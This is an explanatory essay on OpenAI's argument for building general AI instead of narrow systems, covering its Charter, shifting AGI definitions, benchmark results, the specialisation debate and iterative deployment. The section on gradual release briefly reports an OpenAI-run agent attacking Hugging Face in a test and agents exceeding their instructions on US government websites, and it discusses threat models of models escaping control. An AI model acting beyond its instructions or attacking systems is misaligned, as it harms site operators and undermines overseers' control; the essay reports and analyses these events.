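# OpenAI's case for building artificial general intelligence rather than narrow systems

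## What OpenAI says it is building, from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Since 2018, OpenAI has said that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and that it will try to build AGI itself. It could instead build many separate systems, each for a single task such as forecasting storms or reading X-rays. OpenAI has defended its choice in essays, policy statements and interviews, but has never argued the whole case in one document. Its case depends heavily on what it means by AGI, and it has changed its wording several times.

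### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and AGI

A narrow system does one task or works in one field. An email spam filter, for example, only sorts messages. Narrow systems can also be complex. A passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted on his weblog includes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, among landmark systems that were each trained for one purpose.

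A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many tasks its makers did not list in advance. ChatGPT runs on such models. The same model can draft a letter to a landlord, explain a medical bill or repair a spreadsheet formula, and OpenAI did not write a separate program for each task. A specialised model is a general-purpose model that engineers have trained further, or given extra components, for one field such as law.

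AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. A shopkeeper, for example, could hand over all the shop's orders, accounts, complaints and tax returns to an AGI. It would handle them for months as a good employee would, cope with problems nobody had prepared it for, and do equally well in a solicitor's office. A general-purpose model differs from AGI in how much of the work it can do, how reliably, and with how little supervision. These are matters of degree, so people can disagree about whether a given model qualifies. "Superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work.

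### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not specify how the systems work inside or how many there are. On a literal reading, a large enough collection of narrow systems, each better than people at its own trade, could satisfy it. OpenAI probably did not have this in mind, given the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

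Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the economic definition of AGI in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She argued that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition favours productivity over things like ethical judgement and care.

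The Charter's commitments come under four headings. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the good of all, to avoid uses that harm humanity or concentrate power unduly, and to put its duty to humanity first. It expected to need a great deal of money and said it would work to minimize conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders. "Long-term safety" covers research on making AGI safe and a promise about rivals. Under "technical leadership", OpenAI claimed that it must be at the cutting edge to have any effect. Under "cooperative orientation", it promised to work with other institutions and to provide public goods, which in 2018 meant publishing most of its research. It expected to publish less later for safety and security reasons.

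OpenAI also made an unusual promise about rivals. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it, because it feared that the last stretch of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It did not say who would estimate that chance or judge whether a rival's values were sound.

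Sutskever, then a leading researcher at the company, explained the document's purpose in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). He said there were established norms for building a strong technical laboratory, but hardly any precedent for an organisation that wanted the long-term effects of the technology to go well. The article described OpenAI's nonprofit status as reassuring because it freed the company from pleasing shareholders. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had restructured as a for-profit business, ceding almost three quarters of the nonprofit's control to investors and employees, and had dropped the reference to safety from the mission statement in its tax filing.

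The Charter uses the word "AGI" twelve times and never mentions narrow systems. OpenAI wrote that it would "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so, but it gave no reason to prefer AGI to a collection of task-specific systems. It came closest to an argument in the passage on technical leadership, but there it assumed that AGI would arrive and gave only a reason for OpenAI to be among those building it. OpenAI did not give reasons for wanting AGI built until later.

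### How the description changed

Willison compared OpenAI's tax filings year by year and found that the phrase "general-purpose artificial intelligence" first appeared in their mission statement in 2021. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Unlike the earlier definition, this one does not mention work or wages. Johnson thinks it is no better, because it does not specify which humans, smarter at what, or with the help of which tools.

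By then OpenAI was also justifying the goal by its potential benefits, which it said included abundance, a faster economy and new scientific knowledge. It argued that with so much to gain, stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. It also called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and said progress would likely continue from there. OpenAI kept to that view in 2025, when it again described the first AGI as one point in a series and Altman published his essay "The Gentle Singularity". Reaching AGI matters less if it is only one point on a continuum, and Altman drew that conclusion himself in December 2024. He said people would reach AGI sooner than most expected and it would "matter much less", as Heath reported in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*.

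OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main commercial partner, required a way to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would then lapse. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) describes how this provision changed. According to documents that reporters obtained in 2024, the two companies had agreed that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. On 27 April 2026 they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue regardless of technological progress, and Willison tentatively concluded that the clause no longer applied.

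One day before that announcement, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, which gave OpenAI's goal as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He did not define "truly general". He contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised and held by people. This statement, too, left out narrow systems. Altman assumed that somebody will build general AI and presented a choice about who will own it.

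In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, listed three aims in *Built for broad benefit* (2026): an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. Altman and Brockman had already discussed a "personal AGI" in April, on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). The term's meaning is unclear. If the 2018 definition still holds, everyone would have the use of a system that outperforms people at most paid work, but the term could also mean an assistant that knows its user well, which could be much less capable.

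### Most work, but not everything

In the June statement, Altman and Pachocki also wrote, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," which seems at odds with the Charter. They called such a future unfulfilling and dangerous. They wrote that people should go on setting direction and making trade-offs, and should bring judgement, taste and care to the work.

Strictly speaking, the two texts are compatible, because the Charter's definition is about what a system can do and the June sentence is about what people should leave to it. The definition also covers only "most" work, not "everything", and a system can be highly autonomous in carrying out a task without having chosen it. Johnson's complaint about the economic yardstick even helps OpenAI here, because the judgement and care she finds missing from the definition are close to what Altman and Pachocki reserve for people.

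Taken as a forecast, though, the two positions fit together badly. A cheap system that beats people at most paid work gives every employer a reason to use it in place of staff, and OpenAI does not make that decision for them. Altman and Pachocki did call for an international body able to slow development at the frontier, but the aim is to let safety and society catch up, and a delay would not protect anyone's job permanently. Their own first aim is to "increasingly automate the research process itself", with AI systems perhaps doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. In April, Altman had also acknowledged that governments may need new economic models if everyone is to share in the gains. The two positions don't contradict each other, but OpenAI has not explained why a world with AGI in the 2018 sense would stop short of the automation it says it does not want.

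### "Our principles" and the promise to a rival

*Our principles* is about twice as long as the Charter and uses the word "AGI" twice without defining it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that the company now cares less about AGI and more about spreading its technology widely. The conclusion about spreading technology is right, but the one about AGI looks doubtful because OpenAI talked about AGI for everyone on Earth in its June statement, six weeks later.

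The five principles are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They keep much of the Charter. Democratisation and universal prosperity continue its concern with broad benefit, and Altman added that AI laboratories should not be the only ones making the key decisions about AI. Cooperation now falls under resilience, which means society's capacity to withstand new dangers such as engineered pathogens. Altman presented resilience as an extension of iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing successively stronger systems and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. He said that OpenAI must also keep working on alignment, or making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend and value. The Charter's fiduciary duty to humanity has no counterpart in the new text. Adaptability is the main new idea. OpenAI expects to revise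 its principles and promises to be open about when, how and why.

The list no longer includes the promise to assist a rival. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods in which it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker than the Charter's commitment because it is only an expectation, it has no trigger, and OpenAI would later resume its own work, whereas under the Charter it would stop competing. A comparison on the site index.vn overstates the change, reading the new text as an implicit decision to put competitiveness ahead of AI for everyone. The relevant passage is about trading some empowerment for more resilience, by which Altman means protection against harm.

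The promise is absent from *Our principles*, the document OpenAI now offers as its guide, but OpenAI has not withdrawn or amended the Charter, which still contains it. The wording of the Charter's AGI definition has not changed since at least March 2019, and the full document, including the rival clause, was still on the company's website in June 2026. In 2023, OpenAI cited the clause as one of the ways it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026, shortly before *Our principles* appeared, OpenAI (2026) was still telling visitors to its forum that its original charter governs the company.

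It is hard to see what could trigger the Charter's commitment to stop competing with a project that comes close to AGI first. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By then, any rival of similar strength could reasonably have claimed to meet the Charter's two-year trigger, and OpenAI kept competing. The company could reply that no rival was ahead of it, or that none was sufficiently value-aligned, and the Charter doesn't give anyone else the power to decide. If OpenAI believes it has already reached AGI, no other project can now come close "before we do".

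### Whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he closed the briefing with the words quoted in its title. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman said he had once expected a single big moment, but AGI had come in bits and pieces.

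Altman has been moving away from the word for longer. The same month he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, he called it "a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS noted in *Sam Altman* (2025), and said that he preferred OpenAI's five-level scale to a yes-or-no question. By August he was saying that the term was not useful, a reversal that Goldman (2025) described in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. In October he told Stratechery, in *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, that OpenAI was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", without distinguishing the terms. In December he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", a phrase that Windows Central quoted. Around the launch of Astra he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and, Information Age reported, said in the same interview that it was "sort of" here.

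OpenAI has therefore made no formal declaration, and the evidence Brockman offered would not settle whether Astra is AGI. He pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Forlini reported that Astra scored 99.9% on it with an enhanced set of tools and 66% with the standard set, while OpenAI's previous best model had scored 7.8%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers only one part of intelligence, and that he would be very surprised if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

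Neither the score nor the hat has much to do with the Charter's test, which is whether a system outperforms people at "most" economically valuable work. Solving puzzles, even a child's, is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass it. OpenAI's demonstrations of Astra are more relevant, since people are paid to draft tax returns and lay out circuit boards, but a handful of jobs is far from "most". Siegler thinks that Brockman was simply using AGI as the marketing term it has become, and that OpenAI had done much to give the term its significance in the first place. Altman and Brockman have kept the term in the mission but stopped using it as a test. This changes the argument with those who favour narrow systems less than one might expect, because they object to generality, which OpenAI has wanted under every wording.

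## Do general systems do more good than narrow ones?

OpenAI has defended general systems mainly by pointing to their wide range of uses. In *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), Brockman and Sutskever compared AGI to the computer, which people use for a huge variety of tasks and whose effects nobody could have described in 1900. They thought the effects of AGI were just as "hard to describe (or even predict)". As an example, they imagined a network of AI doctors that would build up more clinical experience than any human could, make excellent diagnoses, understand how treatments work across many conditions, and cost so little that everyone could use it.

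Brockman and Sutskever did not develop the argument much further. In a fuller version, pieced together from this and later statements, a narrow system gets built only if somebody picks a task, decides that it is worth the money and collects the data. Tasks that are rare, that matter mostly to poor people, or that nobody has thought of yet tend not to get a system. A general system can take them on at little extra cost. And if its best uses are unpredictable, no list of narrow projects will include them all.

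OpenAI itself made the last step of the argument in May 2026, when it announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry (OpenAI, 2026). It argued that a model that can keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant fields could also help in biology, physics, engineering and medicine, and eventually automate more of research itself. Faster research would benefit every field that depends on it.

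The doctor example is weaker than the argument it illustrates, because medicine is one field and a network of purely medical systems would fit the description equally well. A defender could reply that a doctor's work includes other things, such as calming a frightened patient or writing to an employer. The comparison with computers has a similar weakness. Computers are general, but people get much of the benefit through programs written for one purpose, such as payroll.

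### General methods against hand-built ones

Breadth would be worth much less if specialist systems beat a general one at every task. OpenAI argues that general methods overtake hand-built ones as computing power grows, a pattern AI researchers call the "bitter lesson" after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei et al., 2025) tests this on two of OpenAI's own systems, using the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The contest has six problems worth 600 points in total, divides each into subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem.

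OpenAI built o1-ioi from o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, by training it further on hard programming problems and adding software designed for the contest. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs, and it also wrote generators for random test inputs. The software grouped programs that gave the same outputs, then used a scoring formula tuned on earlier years' problems to rank the groups and choose what to submit. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. Fifty submissions picked at random would have averaged 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360.

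The later model, o3, did not use the procedures built for the contest. It worked on each problem as a whole and wrote 1,024 solutions for each, and the team submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. These scored 395.64. During training, o3 had also developed a way of checking its work, often writing a slow, simple program and comparing its outputs with those of its faster one. On CodeForces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o3 reached 2724, roughly the top 0.2%, and o1-ioi reached 2214, roughly the top 2%.

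This comparison does not isolate the effect of the hand-built rules, because OpenAI had also given o3 more training and newer data. It tested o3 after the contest, though it checked that the problems were not in the training data. A simple rule still picked o3's 50 submissions. The test also did not include a narrow system, since o1-ioi was built on a general model. Specialising raised o1's CodeForces rating from 1673 to 2214, a slightly bigger gain than the one from o1-ioi to o3. The results do suggest that a model tuned for one contest may soon be beaten by a newer model without the tuning, but they do not show how well o3 would have done with the same tuning.

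### Two results in mathematics

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for gold. It worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and three former medallists graded each proof. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a thread in which Alexander Wei, whose team built the model, wrote that OpenAI had achieved this result "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". Wei's colleague Noam Brown contrasted the model with earlier systems for Go and poker, which took researchers years to build and could do little else.

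The model had some preparation for the contest, though Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said it had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Generality alone was not enough to win a medal. The best of the publicly available models that the website MathArena tested on the same problems scored 13 points, six short of bronze. OpenAI's model could reason for hours, and OpenAI had new training techniques for work that is hard to check.

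The geometry result of May 2026 is stronger evidence, because it settled a question that people had failed to settle for nearly 80 years. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully rescaled grid does slightly better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that, with the maximum growing no faster than *n* to the power 1 + o(1), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* increases.

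OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of *n*. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose. It said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem in particular, though it had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

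Breadth clearly helped with this proof. Erdős's construction uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, a field few people expected to matter here. A program that only searched for arrangements of points would probably have missed the connection. But a system trained on all of mathematics and nothing else might have found it, so the result is better evidence for breadth within mathematics than for building a model that also handles non-mathematical tasks.

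### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that AI research should give up generality as its goal. They say the same AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. Capacity and energy are limited, so a system that spreads them over many tasks has less for each. Training on conflicting tasks can also make a model worse at them, which is known as negative transfer. Some large general models already use only a subset of their parameters for each query, which Goldfeder and colleagues count as specialisation inside the model.

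For theoretical support, they cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It means, roughly, that no method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose one forecaster always predicts that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, and another always predicts a change. The first may do better in our world, but for every imaginable world in which the weather persists, there is another in which it changes, so the two forecasters do equally well on average across all of them.

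The theorem probably matters little for real tasks, because nobody needs a system that does well in every imaginable world. Drafting contracts and planning deliveries take place in the same world and use the same language and arithmetic, so learning one can help with the other. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. The theorem does count against a machine that is best at anything computable, but AGI as the Charter defines it only has to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

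Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite time and memory, so they can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. They are right, but that fraction includes all the work people are now paid to do.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a practical argument that does not depend on the theorem. They accept the bitter lesson and expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system for proteins, but they still think the system will do better if it concentrates on proteins. OpenAI's test of o3 does not refute this, because it did not compare o3 with a programming specialist given the same resources. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can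 quickly learn to exceed people at any task people can do, which many readers would call general.

### How much specialising adds

The chip-maker NVIDIA has measured how much general-purpose models can gain from specializing in one kind of task. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two of the company's general-purpose models on worked solutions to programming problems. They then added a procedure that submits ten programs, checks the scores and tries again, for up to five rounds. On the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics problems, where gold required 438.3 points, the smaller model's score rose from 130 to 291 after training and to 468 with the procedure. The larger model reached 502.

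The team called this its "general" pipeline, although it was still specialised for programming contests. For IOI 2026 it also built a competition-specific version, which scored 535.4 in an unofficial run during the contest, using up to 760 NVIDIA processors. The best human contestant scored 498.27. In five later runs, the general pipeline averaged 521.72 (ranging from 495.0 to 545.8), so tailoring the system to one event added little, if anything.

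Training for programming in general clearly helped, but the specialists depended on general models. They started as general models and learned from solutions that other general models had written. One of those other models, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, still did better than NVIDIA's larger specialist when each model had a single attempt at the 2025 problems. GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% of the points, compared with 50.7% for the specialist and 59.4% for a version of it that had learned from GLM-5.2. The training also raised the score of the stronger of NVIDIA's two starting models by only 5 percentage points, compared with 27 for the weaker one, though the weaker one had received more training.

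Science offers clearer examples of successful narrow systems. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, whose makers designed both its architecture and its training to predict the shapes of proteins. AFP reported in November 2026 that the three-day forecasts of Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

OpenAI addressed the protein example the same month in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which presents general models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a different task from AlphaFold's. The results are mixed, judging by the figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). In the laboratory, 35 of 322 small proteins (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%.

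The two rates come from separate experiments, so the gap is only a rough guide. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and selected the candidates to test. In a second experiment, which involved rewriting the binding loops of six antibody-like proteins, 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound. An unreleased OpenAI model scored 43.7% on a computer-scored design test, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but laboratory tests have not yet confirmed that result.

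### Cost, and the specialists OpenAI sells

A narrow system that performs no better than a general one can still be worth using if it is cheaper to run. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose "societies" of small models, each expert in one field such as contract law or organic chemistry. Each model would learn from an explicit map of how its field's concepts relate. A small general model would divide up the user's question and send the parts to the right experts. They think such a society could approach the breadth of AGI and make a single giant model unnecessary. The design is still a proposal, and it would still depend on a general model to handle incoming questions.

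Belova and colleagues cite an estimate of about 29 watt-hours for one long query to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, in a data centre. A short query to a small model on a laptop chip uses less than 0.001 watt-hours. They warn that the workloads don't match, because the long query had an input of 10,000 tokens, or word fragments, and the short one had 64. The estimate for the same long query to the same model falls to about 7 watt-hours when Microsoft's cloud service runs it. Using less energy per query may not reduce total energy use, because people may make more queries.

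OpenAI's own products allow a fairer comparison, because a specialised model and a general one were tested on the same tasks. OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, to organisations it has vetted. On a genomics test, GPT-Rosalind scored 21.6% and the general GPT-5.5 scored 20.4%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), and GPT-Rosalind used 31% fewer tokens. On questions about real laboratory procedures, GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%, with GPT-Rosalind using 5.3% fewer tokens. Token counts are only a rough measure of cost.

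GPT-Rosalind is a general model with extra training. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the version in that comparison, describes it as "incrementally trained from GPT-5.5" and comparable to it outside biology. OpenAI also had a reason besides performance to keep the two models separate. It trained the specialist not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and it relies mainly on vetting customers to prevent misuse. Even with the extra training, the model fell well short of the 80% win rate that OpenAI would have counted as a significant ability when it was compared with Ledidi, a free and simple program for designing DNA sequences.

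OpenAI has since released a newer version, documented in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Its other specialised models include GPT-6 Cyber and ChatGPT Images 2.6, both listed on its *Deployment safety* page. GPT-6 Cyber's name suggests that it, too, comes from a general model. OpenAI's practice supports part of each side's case, since biologists get better results from a specialised model, but OpenAI finds it worthwhile to build that model from a general one.

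### From capability to benefit

Winning a contest does not show that a system makes anyone better off. The AI doctors of 2019 would do good only if patients used them and recovered. So far, programming is a better place to look for benefits, because general models are more widely used there than almost anywhere else. For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

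Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more code changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions of a program. The researchers also found that the number of new apps rose moderately across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

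Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At a value this low, extra code is a poor substitute for human effort, and even unlimited code would raise total output only up to a ceiling. The study does not directly measure software quality, and it leaves out programs that companies write for their own use.

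These findings support OpenAI's case for breadth better than the contests do. If the tasks that AI cannot do limit output, a system that can also review and release code should do more good than one that only writes it. A set of narrow tools, one for each stage, might achieve the same. Neither would help much if people don't want more apps, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new ones went unused because they were poor or because people hadn't found them yet. The study also did not compare general systems with narrow ones. A hurricane model that gives a town an extra day's warning may well do more good than thousands of unused apps.

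## Does releasing general AI step by step make it safer?

A system that people can use for almost anything can fail in ways its makers did not anticipate. OpenAI has responded with iterative deployment, which means learning from each release how to make the next one safer. Altman explained the reasons for this policy most fully in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023).

The argument for gradual release starts from OpenAI's claim that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum" very difficult. In a footnote, Altman gave two examples from the company's past. OpenAI had not expected the scale of its models to matter so much, and had to give up its original nonprofit structure to pay for larger ones. It had also believed at first that it should release everything.

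If theory is a poor guide, developers have to learn from systems in use, and they should start with weak ones, while "the stakes are relatively low". A gradual transition also gives people and governments time to see what AI does, adapt the economy and write regulations. OpenAI hoped that this would leave fewer "one shot to get it right" situations. It added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, so a laboratory that stayed behind would learn less about safety. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits.

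In another footnote, Altman separated how soon AGI arrives from how fast AI improves afterwards, which researchers call the takeoff. Each can be fast or slow, and he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was an early AGI with a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff leaves more time to study each system. Altman thought laboratories might find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon, and he also wanted to avoid a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that nobody yet knows how to use well. If researchers discover how to build AGI only in 2045, when powerful chips are plentiful, they could run it on a huge scale at once, and its abilities might improve suddenly. If they discover it while chips are scarce, each improvement has to wait for new hardware.

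This reasoning is weaker if early success makes people buy more chips, as it seems to have done. Altman wrote in 2025 that the economic value of AI had started a self-reinforcing build-out of infrastructure. Those chips are in use, so they are not an overhang yet, but they would become one if somebody found a much more efficient method.

### How gradual is gradual?

Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, objected that the argument does not support OpenAI's pace. A company that took gradualism seriously, he argued, would release a model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. He argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" because the research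 behind them brings dangerous AI closer and leaves less time to work out how to control it.

Alexander then tried to supply the missing defence of OpenAI's speed. He suggested that a careful laboratory with a two-year lead should perhaps wait to slow down until its researchers can study dangerous systems rather than only chatbots. Faster research now might also use up the easy improvements, so that later systems could improve only as fast as companies could buy computers. Finally, a frightening accident would do more good if it came years before the most dangerous systems, because governments would have time to respond. He doubted these arguments because rivals had matched OpenAI's models within months, leaving it no lasting lead, and because the plan relied on companies and governments behaving well later.

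The hope for a useful early scare is the easiest of these to compare with later events. In July 2026, during an internal test, an agent running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The scare has prompted a stronger response from the companies than from the American government. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown. President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information on AI dangers, but he also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

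Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, had a deeper objection. Altman sent him a draft of the 2023 post, and Soares (2023) published his replies in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. He did not think that releasing weak systems would help with the problems that allow only one attempt, or smooth out the sudden changes he expected. A model too weak to escape human control can behave well for years without showing what a stronger one would do, just as a bank learns little about whether a clerk would steal a million dollars by leaving the clerk alone with ten dollars.

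The draft described releasing systems to "avoid" a one-shot scenario, but the published post uses "minimize". The change is a real concession, though Soares felt that Altman had adjusted the wording without engaging with the argument. Soares also pointed out that researchers can learn from existing models by studying how they work inside, and estimated that there would be many years of such work to do if progress stopped.

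OpenAI's best reply is that relying on theory alone would be worse, because it has a poor record. If people cannot test a superintelligence safely, they will need all the experience they can get with weaker systems. OpenAI has also acknowledged the limit Soares had in mind, writing in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Iterative deployment is therefore a sensible way to find ordinary faults, but it is unclear whether it works at the point where Soares expects it to fail.

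### The continuous world, and GPT-2

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to picture AGI as a sudden moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a "discontinuous" world, it said, developers can only practise for that moment by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now saw the world as "continuous", with AGI as one point in a series of systems. In that world, it argued, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

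How much people can learn from iterative deployment therefore depends on how similar successive systems are. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Fortune that the approach works best with frequent releases and small changes between them, and that OpenAI's systems might differ too much from one another (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than OpenAI's previous best model on ARC-AGI-3, which gives some support to this worry. One test can exaggerate a jump, because a model that narrowly fails many puzzles may need only a small improvement to solve them. Still, using only the older model would have given someone a poor idea of how the newer one would handle unfamiliar problems.

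The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), accepted step-by-step release for current models, with precautions. He thought several of OpenAI's models had already brought abrupt changes, and that the most important changes lay ahead, when a safety method might stop working just as its failure became dangerous. He wrote that releasing models in steps is a good idea only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He also thought OpenAI had overlooked how its releases affect other people. ChatGPT set off a surge of spending on AI, and would have done so whether or not progress was smooth.

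OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of its older, over-cautious approach. It announced the language model in February 2019 and at first held it back for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, said the company was rewriting history. He wrote on X that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which he considered an early case of iterative deployment, and that nobody had based the decision on a belief in sudden AGI. He worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

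Brundage seems to be right about the history of GPT-2's release. Nolan reports that OpenAI put out a partial version and then the full model months later, which is a gradual release. In the version of the statement that Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2, but it has since changed this to "initially didn't release". Brundage's worry about the burden of proof has less support in the statement, where OpenAI also wrote that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize". The misuse that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 turned out to be minor, but as Mowshowitz observed, nobody knew that beforehand, and a staged release was an easy way to find out.

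### Why this should favour general models

The argument so far doesn't require a general model. A company could also release a program that reads X-rays step by step. The company could start in one hospital, with a radiologist checking every reading, then add hospitals and relax the checks as it came to understand the program's errors.

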